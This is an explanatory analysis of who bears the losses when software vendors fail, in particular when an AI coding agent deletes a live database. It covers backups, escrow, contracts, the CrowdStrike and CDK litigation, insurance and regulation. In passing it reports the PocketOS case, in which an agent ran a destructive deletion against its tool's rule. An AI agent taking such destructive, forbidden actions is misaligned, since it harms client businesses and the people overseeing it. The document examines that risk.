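Data is portable if the owner can move it to another company's system and use it there. A vendor can restore Railway's snapshots only into the same project and environment, but it can take a standard database export to any host. For a rental office, the equivalent of that export is a file that a competing vendor can import, with each booking still linked to its customer, car and payment. Vendors in a trade could agree on a common format for these files.

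Data portability hardly helps in a three-day outage, because moving to a new vendor takes longer than three days. It helps when the old vendor may never recover, but only if the business exported its data before the failure.

In escrow, a third party holds the vendor's code, its data or both, and releases them under conditions set by contract, usually if the vendor goes bankrupt or abandons the product. After an agent's error, the vendor normally still exists and is trying to recover, so its clients might not be entitled to anything.

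Source code held in escrow would also be of little use to an office with 40 cars, because another company would have to run it and would need the settings and instructions as well. Data escrow looks more promising because it works as a backup controlled by someone other than the vendor. But the vendor's system should only be able to add new copies, not replace old ones. Otherwise, if an agent damages the data in the afternoon, that night's deposit could overwrite the last good copy.

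Escrow could cost each client firm little if the firms share the expense. At a hypothetical price of $5,000 a year, 500 firms would pay $10 each. The argument for escrow here is based on this kind of reasoning, not on measured results.

### Why a second supplier protects less than it seems

Suppose a vendor uses two hosting providers, and each has a 1% chance of being down on any given day. If they fail independently, both are down on 0.01% of days. If part of the risk comes from something they share, the chance is roughly

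$$\Pr(\text{both down}) \approx c + (p - c)^2$$

where p is each provider's total chance of being down and c is the part they have in common. If both rent from the same cloud company and half of their risk comes from there, c is 0.5% and both are down on about 0.5% of days. The second provider then cuts the risk in half instead of by a factor of 100.

A shared dependency is hard to see from outside, as with Railway's hidden dependence on Google Cloud in the May 2026 outage. GitLab's *Incident Review* describes how one faulty change at Google Cloud disrupted several GitLab services at once. A vendor that ran its product on Google Cloud and kept its code at GitLab could have had trouble with both the product and the tools to repair it.

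Using a second AI model has a similar weakness, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

A second supplier can make a deletion worse if the vendor copies every change to it immediately, because the deletion reaches both copies. A copy that runs an hour behind would still have the data if someone stopped the copying within that hour. If the vendor had to switch to this copy, it would lose up to an hour of bookings, which is usually much better than losing them all.

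Some firms can switch suppliers in a hurry. After the May outage, one Railway customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure, according to InfoQ. A vendor can test beforehand whether it could do the same by cutting off access to its whole account with its main supplier for an hour, at a quiet time, and checking that client firms can still open their bookings.

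## Who bears the loss under contracts, insurance and regulation

A vendor pays for separate backups, restore drills and narrow permissions, but its client firms bear most of the loss that results when it lacks them. A client firm can try to recover its loss from the vendor, and the vendor can try to recover some of it from its own suppliers. Contracts usually limit both claims.

### One claim, from the rental office to the model provider

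Suppose the 40-car rental office pays its vendor $300 a month. An agent deletes the vendor's database, and the office, which has made no preparations, loses $11,400. Of this, $5,400 is lost margin and $6,000 is wages for rebuilding its records. Contracts for rented software commonly limit such a claim in these ways:

- Service credits. The vendor refunds part of the fee after an outage. A credit of 10% of the month's fee is $30, and some contracts make the credit the client's only remedy.
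- Exclusion of lost profit. The office can't claim the $5,400, which leaves the $6,000 in wages.
- A liability cap. If the vendor's liability can't exceed the last 12 months' fees, the most the office can recover is $3,600.

At best, then, the office recovers a little under a third of its loss. If the credit is its only remedy, it gets $30.

If all 500 client firms claim $3,600 each, the vendor owes $1.8 million, which is everything it earns from them in a year. Few vendors with ten programmers keep a year's revenue in the bank. A higher cap wouldn't necessarily help the firms, since a bankrupt vendor can't pay them or restore their bookings.

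Large vendors make limited promises too. CrowdStrike (2026) typically warrants that its cloud services will meet general industry standards and largely match its help documentation. Its agreements also generally protect customers against outsiders' claims that its products infringe intellectual property, but that protection doesn't cover losses from an outage.

The vendor can try to recover some of the money from its own suppliers. Suppose it pays its hosting provider $1,000 a month and the maker of its coding tool $400, with the same kind of cap in both contracts. It could recover at most $12,000 from the first and $4,800 from the second, together less than 1% of the $1.8 million. If it uses the AI model only through the coding tool, it may have no contract with the model provider. The caps depend on what the vendor pays each supplier, which has little to do with how much damage a mistake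 can cause.

Each supplier would also have a defense. The hosting provider could point out, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion, that the command came with a valid token. The toolmaker could cite its written rule against destructive commands, and the model provider could blame the vendor for leaving such a powerful token where the agent could access it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how others will use it, while a business that uses the model knows how it is used but may not know its weaknesses. According to the paper, legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. After PocketOS, a vendor could hardly argue that a coding agent deleting a live database is unforeseeable.

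In regulated industries, Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the business that uses the AI and give its suppliers a share that reflects their knowledge and control. Microsoft, which supplies both cloud services and AI, funded their research.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' dispute with CrowdStrike is testing how well a contract protects a vendor. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which did not involve an AI agent, led Delta to cancel 7,000 flights. Delta counts $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel, according to Gizmodo. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that a lawyer for CrowdStrike put the company's liability at less than $10 million. If the lawyer is right, Delta can recover less than 2% of its $500 million net loss from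 CrowdStrike.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of a Georgia state court allowed part of Delta's suit against CrowdStrike to continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasized that Delta can try to prove gross negligence, which is carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasized the claims that Ellerbe dismissed, including fraud and product liability. According to that article, the ruling also suggests that the contract will cap any damages.

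The ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Ellerbe relied on Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, and Delta still has to prove it. The case was in discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, when CrowdStrike reported on the quarter that ended in April 2026.

Gross negligence matters to small firms because courts in many places won't let a contract shield a company from liability for it. A vendor that left a token with full permissions where an agent could find it, and kept its only recent backups in the volume the token could delete, might face a gross negligence claim. But a rental office can't afford two years of legal work to recover $11,400. It would probably have to join a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many, and some contracts prohibit class actions.

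Passengers have had more success against the airline than against its supplier. A federal court dismissed their class action against CrowdStrike in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on May 20, 2026. Delta's passengers, however, can pursue some of their claims against the airline (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). Air travel has its own federal rules, so these cases may not predict outcomes in other trades. But a family without its rental car would most naturally claim against the rental office, which could then owe its customers money that it can't recover from the vendor.

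CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists expenses related to the outage of $60.1 million and $117.7 million, after insurance, in the two fiscal years to January 2026. Another $18.1 million in the following quarter brings the total to about $196 million. Little of this seems to have gone to customers as damages, because the company describes its settlement offers as immaterial and fully offset by insurance. It also gave customers "customer commitment packages", which it accounts for separately.

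### The CDK settlements

Two large settlements by CDK Global do not compensate for its June 2024 outage. One pays car dealers $100 million. According to MotorBiscuit, it is unrelated to the cyberattack and ends a 2017 suit that accused CDK and another company of keeping software prices artificially high.

The other settlement, for $630 million, is with software companies that paid for access to dealers' data. The plaintiffs in *Loop LLC v. CDK Global, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 2025) alleged that CDK had conspired with its competitor Reynolds and Reynolds to restrain trade in data services. Neither settlement shows what a court would award for two weeks without software.

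Businesses sued over the outage itself. In *George D. Manderbach, Inc. v. CDK Global, LLC* (2024), a Ford dealer in Pennsylvania, a car broker in California and two repair shops in Oklahoma blamed poor security for their losses. They sought to represent every US automotive business that "used or relied upon" CDK's services and suffered an interruption, a group they estimated at tens of thousands of firms.

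The words "relied upon" matter because the repair shops alleged no contract of their own with CDK. They couldn't get parts because the dealers that supplied them used CDK's software. A liability cap doesn't bind a business that never signed the contract, but US courts often refuse to award purely financial losses for negligence when the two sides have no contract. The complaint shows how far the harm may have spread, but it isn't evidence that the shops can recover anything.

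People whose personal data leaked have a more established route to compensation. In October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois combined ten suits brought against CDK on behalf of consumers (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Consolidate*). The consumer group TINA.org lists the combined case as pending on its page *CDK Global*.

Other suppliers to vehicle dealers have settled cases about leaked data. A credit-reporting and identity-verification firm agreed to pay $17.5 million, and a district court preliminarily approved the settlement on June 4, 2026 (Orrick, *District court preliminarily approves $17.5M data breach settlement with credit reporting firm*, 2026). The dealer software vendor Motility agreed to a $4.94 million settlement, with two years of credit monitoring for class members who claim it (*$4.94M Motility Software Solutions Settlement Wraps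 Up Class Action*). A vendor looking at these cases might reasonably worry more about an agent that publishes customers' details than about one that deletes client firms' bookings.

### Insurance for a supplier's failure

A client firm can insure against its vendor's failure. This cover, often called dependent business interruption, is usually part of a cyber policy and pays for income lost while a supplier's systems are down. Some policies pay only if someone attacked the supplier, and others also cover accidental failures. Both kinds could cover a client of CDK, which was attacked, but only the second would cover an agent's mistaken deletion. Neither is likely to pay when the software keeps running but applies the wrong tax rate, because nothing has been interrupted.

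The waiting period and the deductible also limit what the insurer pays. In the three-day outage from earlier, the rental office worked partly by hand, lost $2,700 in margin and spent $1,200 on extra wages. Suppose its policy has a 12-hour waiting period and a $2,500 deductible. The waiting period removes $450 of the lost margin, which leaves $2,250. If the policy also covers the wages, the claim is $3,450 and the insurer pays $950. If it doesn't, the insurer pays nothing because the $2,250 claim is below the deductible.

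Insurance helps more in a long outage, until the claim reaches the sub-limit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss within a larger policy. The office might have $250,000 of cover for an attack on its own computers but only $10,000 for a supplier's outage. If it lost $900 of margin a day for 16 days, its claim for margin alone would be $11,450 after the waiting period and the deductible, and the insurer would pay $10,000.

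The share of small firms with cyber insurance therefore overstates the share with useful cover for a vendor's failure. To measure that cover, researchers would have to ask owners whether their policies include supplier outages and accidental causes, and what sub-limit applies. Many owners probably couldn't answer without reading the policy.

Payments from elsewhere can also reduce a claim. United Airlines' cyber insurer argued in federal court that it owes nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. A rental office that received a settlement from its vendor might have the same problem, but one that received only a $30 credit would not.

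The vendor may have its own liability insurance that covers clients' claims against it. If the policy treats all claims from one deletion as a single event with a $1 million limit, 500 client firms share that million, an average of $2,000 each.

### Policies that don't mention AI, and policies that exclude it

Most insurance policies that might cover an agent's error don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agent risk was in silent cover, mainly in cyber, professional liability, directors' liability and general liability policies. That figure is a share of the risk insurers may already have taken on, so it doesn't mean that 90% of agents' errors are insured. A vendor with silent cover may get paid, but it may spend a year disputing with its insurer whether a deletion by its own agent was an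 accidental system failure.

Insurers have started to add AI exclusions, which end the ambiguity about whether a policy covers AI but leave more businesses without cover. A few insurers now offer policies that expressly cover AI, though the terms are inconsistent. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, more than 90% of business leaders said they needed cover tailored to generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.

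Businesses that say in a survey that they would buy a policy may not buy one, and demand is strongest among technology companies and in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if businesses decided their existing policies were inadequate. Several coauthors work for insurers or brokers.

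Insurers may also know too little about what they already cover. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. These results are only loosely comparable, because the surveys covered different groups and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature". But an underwriter who never asks about agents' permissions has little basis for judging whether a policyholder meets either standard.

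Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks that they can't yet insure, such as failures of upstream AI model providers. If an insurer has 1,000 policyholders and gets ten unrelated claims in a normal year, averaging $5,000 each, it pays $50,000. A bad model update that harmed every policyholder would cost it $5 million at once, assuming the same average claim. Lopez and Nkameni note that the EU's insurance authority has named a cloud outage as a key scenario for testing whether cyber insurers could survive a crisis.

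The exclusion makes sense for the insurer, but it removes cover in the event that would hit most client firms at once. It could also lead to disputes in ordinary cases. The PocketOS deletion, for example, had causes at the model, the coding tool, the vendor and the hosting provider. An insurer could attribute it to the upstream model even if the vendor attributed it to permissions. Trout and colleagues point out that such exclusions are unenforceable without adequate logs. A vendor without such logs may find it equally hard to prove that the exclusion doesn't apply.

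### Rules for suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in regulating suppliers whose failure could stop many firms. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to manage and test their technology, report incidents and control the risks from outside suppliers. It also puts critical technology suppliers under direct oversight. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators published the rules for such suppliers in November 2024 (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*).

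Under both regimes, an AI system that supports an important financial service counts as part of the technology the firm must keep resilient. UK firms must set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible scenario. Shelby warns that a limit on downtime can miss a model that stays available while its answers get worse.

Neither regime covers a vendor because it serves garages, dentists or car rental offices. A vendor that also sells to a bank would come under the rules only through that business. Several more general laws do reach some of these vendors:

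| Law | Which vendors it covers | What it does for client firms |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Any that handle personal data for EU businesses | Requires timely restoration of personal data after an incident |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Those that handle patient records for medical or dental practices | Requires backup and disaster recovery plans |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Cloud providers, generally with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in revenue | Requires risk management, including backups, and incident reports |
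| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations | Cloud providers, except small ones | Require security measures and incident reports |

A US vendor of dental software therefore has to have a backup plan, and a vendor serving garages in Germany has to be able to restore the garages' customer details. But these laws mainly protect personal data or the security of networks. They don't make the vendor pay for a week of business a garage loses, and the two cybersecurity laws usually wouldn't cover a vendor with ten programmers.

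The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the British rules to medium-sized and large managed service providers. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to the essential services and digital providers that the rules cover. It was still a bill in July 2026, according to Shelby. Even if it becomes law in that form, a vendor of software for independent garages would be unlikely to be designated, however many garages it served, because garages aren't an essential service under the rules.

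The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap. Its strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as some decisions about people's jobs or credit. Using a coding agent to maintain a booking database wouldn't normally count as high-risk. In May 2026, EU negotiators also provisionally agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 or later.

### Why a vendor may spend too little on prevention

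A vendor that bears only part of its clients' losses has too little reason to prevent them. If it looks only at its own finances, it will pay for a safeguard when

$$C < \Delta p \times (P + R)$$

where C is the safeguard's yearly cost, Δp is how much it lowers the annual chance of a serious failure, P is what the vendor would have to pay its clients, and R is what it would lose when clients leave.

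Suppose a vendor has 500 clients, and a failure would cost each of them $11,400, or $5.7 million in total. A separate backup system with regular restore drills costs $40,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of that failure from 2% to 1%. The system saves the clients an average of $57,000 a year, so it is worth buying. But if the vendor owes each client only a $30 credit, the system saves the vendor an average of $150 a year in payments. Even if the vendor owed each client the full $3,600, it would save only $18,000 a year.

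The strongest reply is that vendors fear losing clients much more than they fear lawsuits. If a fifth of the clients leave after a failure and each would have stayed another three years, the vendor loses $1.08 million in fees, so the safeguard is worth about $10,800 a year to it. If half leave, the safeguard is worth $27,000 a year. In this example, the risk to its reputation gives the vendor far more reason to be careful than the credits do, but still not quite enough.

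Some clients may also prefer the cheaper contract. A vendor that accepted more liability would have to charge more, and a rental office with good data exports and a paper procedure might sensibly keep the lower price and carry the risk itself. This works well only if clients can tell a careful vendor from a careless one. They can easily compare prices and screens, but they can't see whether a vendor keeps its backups in the same volume as the live data.

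CrowdStrike's experience suggests that a vendor can recover from a very public failure. Two years after the outage, the company raised its financial forecast for the year (CrowdStrike, 2026). Clients may have stayed because they concluded that it had fixed the problem and still had the best product available, in which case reputation worked as it should. Or they may have stayed because switching was too much trouble.

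Tekion, a competitor of CDK in dealer software, accuses it of having "prevented, delayed, and discouraged dealers from switching", and in July 2025 a judge allowed the suit to proceed, according to MLex's *CDK must face Tekion's US antitrust lawsuit, judge rules* (2025). Tekion hasn't proved this, and it wants those dealers as clients. If Tekion is right, dealers aren't free to leave, so R is smaller than one would expect from a vendor's bad press.

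Strict liability makes a vendor pay for the harm its product does, even if the vendor wasn't careless. The EU is introducing a version of it for software, with new product liability rules that cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The rules compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal files, so they don't cover a rental office's lost bookings.

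Even if strict liability covered business losses, the vendor's owners wouldn't buy the safeguard. It would reduce expected losses by $57,000 a year, but the owners of a vendor worth $3 million can't lose more than $3 million, so it would save them at most $30,000 a year. Compulsory insurance could give them a reason to buy it. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is $114,000 a year, and an insurer that adds 50% for costs and profit would charge $171,000. The safeguard would cut the premium by $85,500, more than twice what the safeguard costs. Insurance and the safeguard together would add about $21 to each client's $300 monthly fee.

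The history of industrial accidents partly supports this approach. Trout and colleagues write that US worker injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after lawmakers clarified liability and required employers to carry insurance. They credit better technology and safety practices, which insurers' inspectors encouraged. But technology might have improved anyway, and an insurer can't see which passwords an agent can reach as easily as a factory inspector could see an unguarded machine.

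The calculation also assumes that an insurer will cover the vendor. Checking a vendor's systems might cost $50,000 a year whatever the vendor's size, which is $100 per client for a vendor with 500 clients and $1 per client for one with 50,000. Small vendors could find insurance too expensive or impossible to get, and strict liability would then push them out of the market. Their clients would move to large vendors, so a failure at any one of them would reach more firms.

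A lighter rule could require every vendor to publish when it last restored a full backup, how long that took, and whether an agent's passwords would let it delete the backups. This would cost a small vendor little beyond the test restore, and a rental office could compare vendors' answers before signing. The rule wouldn't compensate anyone after a failure, and a vendor could give false answers, although a client firm that relied on one might then have a claim for misrepresentation.
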